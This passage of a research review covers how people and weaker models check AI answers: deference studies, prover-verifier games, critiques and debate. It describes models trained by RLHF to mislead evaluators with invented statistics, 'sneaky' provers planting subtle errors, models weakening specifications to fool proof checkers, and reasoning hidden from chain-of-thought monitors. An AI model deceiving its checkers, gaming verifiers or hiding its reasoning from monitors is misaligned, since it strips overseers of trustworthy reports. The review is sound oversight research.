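| People before using the model | 55% |
| People after questioning the model | 69% |
| People after reading both arguments and questioning the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Neither group did better than the model, and the group without the arguments did significantly worse than the model. Talking to the model typically multiplied the odds that people gave its answer by about 4.5 when that answer was right, but also by about 2.2 when it was wrong.

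Each of the 192 participants was given one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 (38%) ended with the right answer. The longer 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* reports that in 20 of those 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people had caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. Catching contradictions may stop working with newer models that contradict themselves less.

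Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy overall. But on the questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. People who had read both arguments also moved less towards the model's answer in general. Because the model was right three times in four, that caution left their stated probabilities further from the truth on average.

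As models improve, it gets harder for a checker to be right more often than someone who always defers to the model. The published figures imply that these participants disagreed with the model in about 18% of the cases where it was right. If they checked a model that was right 98% of the time in the same way, their verdicts would be correct only 81% of the time.

### Research that confirms the answer

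Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and give more weight to evidence for what one already believes. An overseer who sees the AI system's answer first may look for support for it rather than errors in it.

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people had far more time and could consult the web. The 106 participants, freelancers in the United Kingdom, were each paid at least $840 to answer 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. For each question they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and argument (also a 2023 model), gave a second probability, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received six research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

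Participants with the research questions got 73% of their final answers right, and the others got 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. After roughly 16 hours of research each, they were no more accurate than if they had accepted all the model's answers unread, which would have scored 75%.

Doing research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Several treated a failure to find contrary evidence as proof that the answer was right. One wrote that nothing "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. When the model's answer was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

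A rise in confidence after a search can be justified. Suppose an answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search would expose one wrong answer in five but never contradict a right one. Someone who searches and finds no contradiction should then be about 79% sure. People are biased only if they become surer than their search justifies, and the experiment can't show whether they did, because everyone in its two main groups saw the answer before searching. By the end, participants had also moved less towards the model's wrong answers than towards its right ones, so they had not followed it blindly.

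Ten other people answered the same questions using only web search. They too averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two outscored all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. With only ten people, this is at most weak evidence that seeing an answer first moves everyone's score towards the model's, which helps weak researchers and holds back strong ones.

### Ease of reading and a confident tone

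A claim can feel true just because it is easy to read. Psychologists call this ease "fluency", and it can affect an overseer who has no particular trust in the AI system. The undergraduates Selden and Selden interviewed did something similar when they treated the feeling of understanding as a sign of correctness.

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) varied tone, which is related to fluency but not the same. Each of 800 participants read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves, 66% of those with an invented detail, 39% of those with a missing step and 16% of the sound ones.

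Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice here, but the students who judged short proofs accepted unjustified steps less often than other errors. The subject may explain the difference, because readers use common sense to fill gaps in a moral argument so quickly that they don't notice them. An AI-written argument about a power plant or a policy is probably more like a moral argument than a proof. People who missed an error also trusted the system nearly as much as people who had read a sound explanation (3.1 versus 3.2 on a seven-point scale).

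The researchers worded some explanations with hedges such as "might" and others with confident words such as "definitely". People reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones, while their trust barely changed. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize explanations less. But these three figures average 46%, well below the 58% average for the three kinds of error, so they appear to include the sound explanations too. If so, confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as detections, by making people less willing to report errors rather than worse at spotting them.

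### Making the check cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Its example is an AI system that says whether a maze has a way through. If the system marks a route, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations in earlier research instead listed the words or numbers that had influenced the system, which doesn't help anyone check its answer.

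Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental tasks. In the five where the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI system beat both the system alone and unaided people. In the other 24, people with the system beat both only three times, and in those three they did just as well when the system gave no explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. One of the five successes is also the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, where deference may account for part of the gain. Some answers also have no quick check. For example, a marked route proves that a maze has a way through, but no comparable drawing proves that a maze has none.

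Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the role of effort with a simulated AI system that solved mazes. They propose that people weigh the work of checking against the risk of simply agreeing. In five studies with 731 people, the results mostly went as this predicts:

- On easy mazes, explanations did not reduce acceptance of wrong answers. On hard ones they did, since following a route takes much less work than finding one.
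- Explanations that were easier to check reduced acceptance of wrong answers further.
- People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct decision paid more.

Readers therefore defer partly because they choose not to spend effort on checking, and a designer can change that choice. But readers have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as solving the problem. This is probably true of many long AI-written arguments when the reader is a non-expert, who may be unable to solve the problem at all.

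Another approach is to make people think before they can rely on the advice, such as by having them answer first or wait. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such measures reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did. The measures mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the measures also reduced acceptance of correct advice, and people performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least.

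Recchia's participants all gave their own probability before they saw the model's answer, and still moved towards its wrong answers. Neither experiment had a group that skipped this step, so it may have helped somewhat. But people whose first judgement is only slightly better than chance have little reason to stick to it when the model disagrees.

### When approval becomes the target

Training a model on people's approval rewards it for exploiting all of these tendencies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that sound right, the model can improve its score without becoming more accurate.

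Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after such training. To train models to answer questions about long texts, the researchers used two scoring models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they imitated human judgement by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a text, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run.

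| Task and source of reward | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Texts, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' own accuracy, and evaluators put in no less effort afterward. On the texts, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and backed them with invented statistics or selective quotation. Fluency can't explain why wrong programs also became more convincing, because the trained models' programs were harder to read. Evaluators therefore fell back on a few simple tests of their own, which the wrong programs now often passed.

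A review of the code has since weakened the case that ordinary training caused these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training had cut the texts so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring models were not given the texts, so the model could not learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by sounding convincing. For about a third of the programming problems, the model was given only part of the problem, and a limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code.

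When the three reviewers supplied the full texts and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the shortened texts, the newer model's accuracy stayed near chance. The reviewers tested only the version with general preferences and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen's team told them it had left information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

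The evaluators did accept more wrong outputs, so a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. But the corrected run suggests that this depends heavily on what the judge can see. A scoring model that can't see the text is in the same position as an overseer who can't check a claim, and rewarding a model for winning either one's approval teaches it to persuade.

### Telling useful features from reassuring ones

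One way to judge a feature of an explanation is to ask whether a wrong answer would make it look different.

| Feature | If the answer were wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marked route through a maze | It would cross a wall | Makes checking cheaper |
| Units beside each quantity | They would often clash | Makes checking cheaper |
| Exact quotation from a source | The source might lack it or not support the claim | Makes checking cheaper if the reader opens the source |
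| Arguments for both answers | One of them might expose the flaw | May help with errors, but takes longer to read |
| Highlighted facts from the question | They could all be accurate | Mainly raises confidence |
| Confident wording | It could be the same | Mainly raises confidence |
| A statement that the system checked its work | It could be the same | Mainly raises confidence |

Only some of these entries rest on direct tests. The experiments on proof reading, for example, did not isolate units, and nobody in this research tested quotations separately. Designers can still use the comparison. In the argument about the cooling pumps, an overseer could check "Pump A runs from supply 1 and pump B from supply 2, as the wiring diagram shows" against the diagram, but would have nothing to check "a thorough review found the failures independent" against.

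The invented statistics in Wen's experiment also looked like checkable evidence, and they persuaded evaluators who had no time to look for them in the text. An interface could reduce that risk by opening the cited passage beside the claim, so that evaluators can check the claim without searching for the passage.

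## Training models to write solutions that weaker checkers can verify

A model rewarded for convincing a fixed judge can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model, the prover, writes solutions, some deliberately wrong, and the judge, a weaker model called the verifier, keeps training on them to tell which are correct. Researchers hope that solutions a weak model can check will also be easier for people to check.

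### From interactive proofs to a game between models

In an interactive proof, mathematicians design the verifier's questions in advance and prove that a dishonest prover can't fool the verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks could discover such a procedure by playing against each other. In their game, the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the right answer is no.

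They proved that the outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first:

- If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier could use any pattern in them to work out the truth.
- If the verifier already knows the problem when it chooses a strategy, it can simply choose to output the answer to that problem, and it never learns to check anything.
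- If both commit at the same time, before the problem appears, a reliable procedure is one stable outcome, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover.
- If the verifier commits to a rule before the problem appears, the prover does best by sending a valid proof whenever one exists. The verifier then does best with a rule that accepts valid proofs and nothing else.

In one experiment, the verifier had to say whether a plus sign in a grid of red and blue squares was blue. It could look at only part of the grid, so it relied on the prover to tell it where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when it was blue, and that of the most convincing other patch when it wasn't. The verifier learned to accept only the patches that contained a blue plus.

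A verifier can be accurate during training without checking the prover's claims, because it may rely on some habit in the prover's messages, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell". To test for this, they froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it. The verifier still rejected every false claim. When the researchers optimised the messages directly, it rejected 99% of them. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover rejected none.

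### How OpenAI applied the game to written solutions

In the 2024 work by Kirchner and colleagues, the verifier reads a written solution to a grade-school mathematics problem and scores how likely it is to be right. Let π(x) be the prover's solution to problem x. Let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z has the right final answer and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict, where 1 means full acceptance. In this notation, completeness and soundness are:

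- **Completeness:** for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that both conditions hold exactly when the game has a stable outcome in which the verifier commits first. The proof assumes that a prover can represent any function from problems to solutions, which no real model can, so the theorem motivates the training but doesn't guarantee that it works. The definition of "correct" depends only on the final answer, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct.

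The training ran as follows:

1. Divide the training problems in half, so that the prover and the verifier never train on the same ones.
2. Train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.
3. Train the prover in two roles, which its instructions set. In the helpful role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
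4. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting point, and repeat.

In the sneaky role, the model is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and not to make it obvious. When a trick fools the verifier in one round, the verifier trains on it in the next, so the prover has to find another.

The verifier learns by comparison. Given a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, with scores V(right) and V(wrong), its loss is

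−log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

plus a small penalty on large scores. (The published formula leaves out the minus sign, without which the training would rank wrong solutions above right ones.) If the right solution scores 2 and the wrong one 0, the loss is about 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, it is about 2.13.

### A worked example of the prover's reward

In each role, the prover writes several solutions to each problem. The reward depends on V′, a solution's score minus the average score of its batch. A solution with V′ of 0 or less gets a reward of −1. A solution with V′ above 0 gets V′ if its correctness fits the role and −V′ if it doesn't.

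Suppose a batch has four solutions with scores of 3.5, 1.5, 0 and −1, for an average of 1. The table shows the rewards for this batch when the prover is in the helpful role and when it is in the sneaky role.

| Solution | Score | V′ | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 3.5 | 2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| B, wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| C, right | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

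In the helpful role, the wrong solution B is penalized less than the right solution C, because C failed to convince the verifier. This violates the theorem's condition that every solution that fits the role must receive a higher reward than every solution that doesn't.

Kirchner and colleagues deliberately broke the condition by also trying a reward that puts correctness first, giving every solution that doesn't fit its role a flat −2. Training went worse, probably because a verifier could do well by recognising the sneaky role's style without finding any errors. The two roles had quickly developed different styles. With the reward in the table, a very small model could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but by the last round it could do little better than guess.

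### What the contractors could judge

In the main human test, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with at most 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. They saw solutions from the starting model, from two stages of training for correctness alone, and from each round of the helpful prover. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so rejecting everything would have scored about 50%. The researchers report only overall accuracy, so readers can't separate the detection rate from the false-alarm rate.

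According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), contractors made nearly twice as many errors when checking solutions from a model trained only for correctness as when checking less optimised ones. That model had started to solve each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. The contractors' accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve.

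With checkability training, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's. But the helpful prover achieved only about half the accuracy gain that training for correctness alone had produced. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall the legibility tax.

The time limit makes the harm from correctness-only training hard to interpret. Solutions became longer as well as stranger, and a contractor may not finish reading a long one in 45 seconds. Some of the extra errors might disappear if contractors had five minutes.

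The comparison also doesn't show that training against the verifier gives a better trade-off between accuracy and legibility than stopping early. A model partway through correctness-only training is less accurate but more legible than it is at the end, and at the helpful prover's level of accuracy it might have been just as easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped there, but say they know of no principled way to choose the stopping point. The improvement between rounds is better evidence for their method, because the helpful prover became more accurate and more legible at the same time.

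### Deceptive solutions and the flawed pilot

The sneaky prover's errors became harder to find as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9, but then wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. Both multiplications are correct, so a reader has to go back to the problem to see that the first 5 should be a 3.

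Soundness depends most on whether people can reject sneaky solutions, but the only evidence on this comes from a pilot study. Ten contractors had a minute per solution, and their accuracy on sneaky solutions started fairly high and fell over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order, over about a month. Practice would have raised their accuracy in later rounds, so the true fall may be larger than measured, but tiredness or boredom could also have caused a fall on their own. In an appendix, Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed because of this ordering.

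The main study contained no sneaky solutions, so the wrong solutions contractors saw were mistakes the model made while being rewarded for correct ones. The study therefore shows that people can check solutions meant to be correct, but leaves open how well they could check solutions meant to deceive them.

The pilot also tested a simpler scheme, in which the prover is not assigned a role and its reward is the verifier's score. The verifier became harder to fool in at least some tests, but people's accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds. A plausible explanation is that wrong solutions earn as much as right ones if they are equally convincing, so the reward does not favour solutions whose errors are easy to spot. In each round, the prover trained until fewer than a fifth of its answers were right. But a study with ten contractors could easily miss a modest benefit, and Kirchner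 and colleagues conclude only that they lack evidence of one.

### How weak the verifier should be

Most of the experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training went similarly with larger verifiers, up to about a sixtieth of the prover's power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, the prover's solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with a long string of promises to define "useful concepts" and concludes that the answer is $385.

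Training also failed when the verifier was as large as the prover. The verifier didn't become harder to fool from round to round, and the prover's solutions became accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it, but poor tuning could be the cause here too.

Between these extremes, a stronger verifier is harder to fool. The researchers trained new provers only to attack verifiers of different sizes. After the first round, none of the attacks beat a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's power within 8,000 training steps, while two of the three kinds of attack could still beat the usual verifier until round 4. But if the verifier stands in for a person, its strength should match the person's. Nobody has worked out what size of model corresponds to a hurried contractor, let alone a government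 official reading a safety case.

### Separating the solver from the writer

The legibility tax may arise because the prover works out the answer in the same chain of thought that the verifier reads, so it can't use notes that would help it think but confuse a reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the first model's working into a readable solution. They also warned that training the working itself to satisfy a checker might teach a model to hide its intentions.

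Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried this separation. They trained a solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working in one of two roles. The faithful translator had to keep the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator was given the right answer and had to end with a wrong one. The verifier learned to tell right answers from wrong ones in both kinds of translation.

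The reward uses v′, the verifier's score rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within each group of four translations.

| Role | v′ above 0 | v′ of 0 or less | Answer breaks the role's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, solver right | +v′ | −2 | −2 |
| Faithful, solver wrong | −v′ | −2 | −2 |
| Sneaky | +v′ | −2 | −2 |

They used much smaller models than OpenAI's and measured accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

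| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

On these figures the tax has vanished, but the translator could match the solver's accuracy just by copying its answers. The translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. The 22.3% may also exaggerate the tax. Kim and Lee point out that their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which could have been another main cause of its low score.

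Making the translation checkable is harder, and there is only limited evidence of success. The sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first to find convincing wrong proofs, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. Kim and Lee also judged from samples that the faithful translations became shorter and better organised, but they did not test them on human readers.

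### What keeps a translation faithful

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. The definition says nothing about the steps in between, and one of their own samples shows the consequence. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today. How many did it lend in total? The solver correctly computes 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The two translations from the last round of training are, in essence:

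| | Faithful translation | Sneaky translation |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 42 | 42 |
| Today | 3 × 42 = 126 | 3 × 42 = 126 |
| Answer | 168 | 126 |

The faithful translation no longer includes the addition that gives the answer. Kim and Lee praise it for getting straight to the point, but its argument differs from the sneaky one only in the last line. A reader has to do the missing step to tell which is right, and on a harder problem the reader might not be able to. Before training, the translator was wordy but included the addition.

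Lamport's rule that a proof must end by deriving its own claim would catch this omission. A simple program could apply the rule to arithmetic by checking that the final answer is the result of a written calculation. The program would reject the faithful translation above but pass the sneaky one, because 126 is the result of a calculation. It therefore tests whether a proof is complete, not whether it is sound.

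A translator can also make a bad solution look good. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and the translator has to present those answers too. In the theoretical version of the game, the faithful translator gets a higher reward for making a wrong answer convincing, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that it then does the same job as the sneaky one. The practical reward, in the second row of the reward table, is meant to discourage this. But v′ can't exceed about 1.7 in a group of four, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer loses less than the flat 2 points deducted for a below-average score. For wrong answers, the reward is therefore still higher for a translation that is slightly more convincing than average than for one that is below average.

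An overseer could reduce this risk by comparing the translation with the original working, perhaps with the help of another model. This would work only if the original working is readable, and translation was supposed to make that unnecessary.

### Code, and problems without known answers

All of this training depends on knowing the right answers in advance, which is possible for grade-school problems but usually not for the problems overseers most need help with. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained to be legible on problems with known answers would stay legible on problems without known answers, but they did not test this.

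A test can expose an error that nobody can see by reading the code. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests for them. A test counts as sound if a known correct program passes it, and as useful if a wrong program fails it. A failed test gives a person just one input and its expected output to check. But the training requires a correct program for every problem.

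A proof checker can confirm that a program meets its specification. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) explains how a model can exploit this by changing what has to be proved. The model can weaken a requirement until it is trivially true, exclude the difficult inputs, or add an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The researchers therefore run a separate audit whose verdict overrides the checker's. This is again the problem of statement fidelity, but here training rewards a mismatch between the formal specification and the intended task.

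In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied whether the reasoning of existing models helps weaker models, without training any of them to be legible. They collected 84,396 samples of reasoning from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. They then gave a small model the first 2% of a stronger model's reasoning, followed by increasingly large portions, and recorded how often the small model reached the right answer. They call the average success rate "transfer utility".

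More accurate models tended to help less. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the problems right but came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy and first for transfer utility. The overall correlation was −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues give a range of −0.42 to −0.36, which is probably narrow because there were many problems. A standard calculation based on the 12 models gives a range of roughly −0.8 to 0.2, so the pattern may not hold for other models.

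They also asked small models to judge whether the working was right. On competition mathematics, when the working had high transfer utility, the small models caught more errors and a larger share of the solutions they flagged were wrong. On the logic puzzles, high transfer utility made their flags more reliable but did not help them catch more errors. On the science questions, it made no difference once the researchers controlled for length. This is probably because a reader can recompute a step of algebra but not a fact about chemistry. An argument about a power plant or a drug depends on many such facts.

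### Whether reasoning models' own working is readable

Much of the worry about unreadable reasoning goes back to Jose (2025). *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that several models, including DeepSeek's R1, often mixed nonsense phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent final answer. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 test on a different company's servers. The average illegibility score, assigned by a language model, fell from 4.3 to 2.3. A fifth of the original samples had scored 7 or more, but none in the repeat scored above 5. R1 also answered slightly more questions correctly. The original servers had probably been running the model badly, and Jose accepted the criticism.

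Other evidence of strange written reasoning doesn't depend on that test. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* quotes OpenAI's o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" and suggests that its language drifted because nothing in training rewarded ordinary English. Even readable steps may contribute little to the answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the final answer.

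By late 2026, the larger concern was reasoning that models never write down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) attributes Astra's ability to reason outside the usual written sequence to a technique called recurrent depth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

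Reasoning that a model doesn't write down matters most to people who read its working for signs that it intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described this monitoring as useful but fragile, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties it relies on are weakening. An overseer who only has to decide whether a solution is right doesn't need the working, provided that the written solution is complete. But if a model can do 40 minutes of mathematics without writing anything, it can also leave those steps out of its solution. Developers then have to train it to include them, which makes methods like Kim and Lee's more important and their missing addition more worrying.

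### Whether a small model can stand in for a person

The approach assumes that a person can check what a small model can check. The best evidence is the main human test by Kirchner and colleagues, in which contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions even though the training used no human judgments. But the test used only one dataset of easy problems whose solutions follow a standard form. The same things are more likely to be difficult for both a person and a small model in such problems than in research mathematics.

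Results with other measures suggest the opposite. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on several kinds of reasoning traces for questions about the timing of events. Three of the four models did best when trained on R1's raw traces. But 100 people rated R1's traces the hardest to follow and the most tiring. They preferred short, program-generated traces, which were among the worst for training. How well a trace trains a model is therefore a poor guide to how readable people find it. This is only indirect evidence about checking, because nobody in the study had to find an error, and people's ratings have often failed to match their accuracy.

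Small models and human checkers also differ in ways that matter for long arguments. A small model processes every line, while a person gets tired, skips lines and forgets definitions from 40 pages earlier. The verifier in OpenAI's experiment had trained on many thousands of labelled solutions, including the same prover's earlier deceptive ones, while the human contractors never learned whether their verdicts were right. But a person may know facts that a small model lacks. A prover that writes for the small model could therefore spend pages on what the person already knows and explain too little of what the person needs.

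Researchers could test the assumption more directly by repeating the pilot with sneaky solutions from all rounds, mixed with helpful ones and shown in random order. Some readers would have 45 seconds and others as long as they want. If the assumption holds, solutions that fool the verifier should also fool people, and readers should have a lower false-alarm rate, without a lower detection rate, on solutions from later rounds of the helpful prover. The same readers could judge Kim and Lee's translations beside the solver's original working, which would show whether translation makes errors easier to find or only makes the text shorter.

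## Critiques and opposing arguments as aids to the checker

No matter how clearly a model writes its solution, the overseer still has to find any error in it. A critique is a comment in which a second person or AI system says what is wrong with an argument. The overseer then has to decide whether the objection is sound, rather than search for the error themselves.

In the argument about the two cooling pumps, for example, a critic could object that the wiring diagram shows both pumps on the same power supply, so their failures are not independent. The overseer then only has to look at the diagram to check the objection.

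Suppose a critic reads 100 solutions, 10 of them wrong, and objects to 8 of the wrong ones and 9 of the right ones. The overseer reads only those 17 objections, and upholds 6 of the 8 against wrong solutions and 3 of the 9 against right ones. The detection rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 3%. The overseer in this report's first example, who read all 100 solutions without help, had the same detection rate but a false-alarm rate of 10%. However, an overseer who reads only objections can't catch the two wrong solutions the critic missed, and one who upholds every objection is relying entirely on the critic's judgment.

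### How a debate runs

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, so each acts as the other's critic. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their judges. It depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used human debaters and questions about short stories that the judge could not read. Their debates ran as follows:

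1. The judge reads a question with one right and one wrong answer, and gives a probability for each.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for an assigned answer, without seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, and gives new probabilities.
4. Debater A replies, then debater B. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations that the software confirms are in the story.
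5. The judge stops, or pays a small penalty to repeat steps 3 and 4.

The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gives the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at once with 50% on each answer scores −1. A judge who continues twice and reaches 80% on the right answer scores about −0.42.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears one adviser argue for one answer. In most experiments the researchers assign that answer at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that this is a weak baseline, because beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Two-sided consultancy is a harder test. Two advisers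 argue for opposite answers without seeing or answering each other's arguments, so any advantage debate has over it must come from the replies.

### Early experiments with human judges

The first experiments found no benefit from opposing arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues in effect tested two-sided consultancy. They gave 194 people 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Quotations chosen by the arguments' writers made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes. The judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly with the arguments and 74.8% with only the story and quotations. The difference was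 not significant.

Michael and colleagues got a better result with debaters mostly from New York University's debating team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. With GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, largely because GPT-4 argued badly for wrong answers and chose poor evidence.

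Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate between AI systems in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with neither. In tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

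Judges in the two successful experiments could not read the story themselves, so debate may have helped partly by bringing them evidence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the human consultants quoted slightly more of the story per round than the debaters did, and their judges did worse. An opponent seems to have made the evidence more useful by exposing what a dishonest consultant left out. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant.

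The debates failed for other reasons. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the debater with the right answer had not used important evidence from the story. In 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could answer the judge's latest reasoning. A rule requiring one more round in either situation would be easy to add.

Software confirmed the quotations in both experiments. Khan and colleagues warn that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

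### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges had no reason to be biased about the story questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with strong views on COVID-19, half of whom agreed with the scientific consensus and half of whom were sceptical of it. Participants judged factual claims before and after either a debate between two copies of GPT-4o or a consultancy with one copy.

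| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

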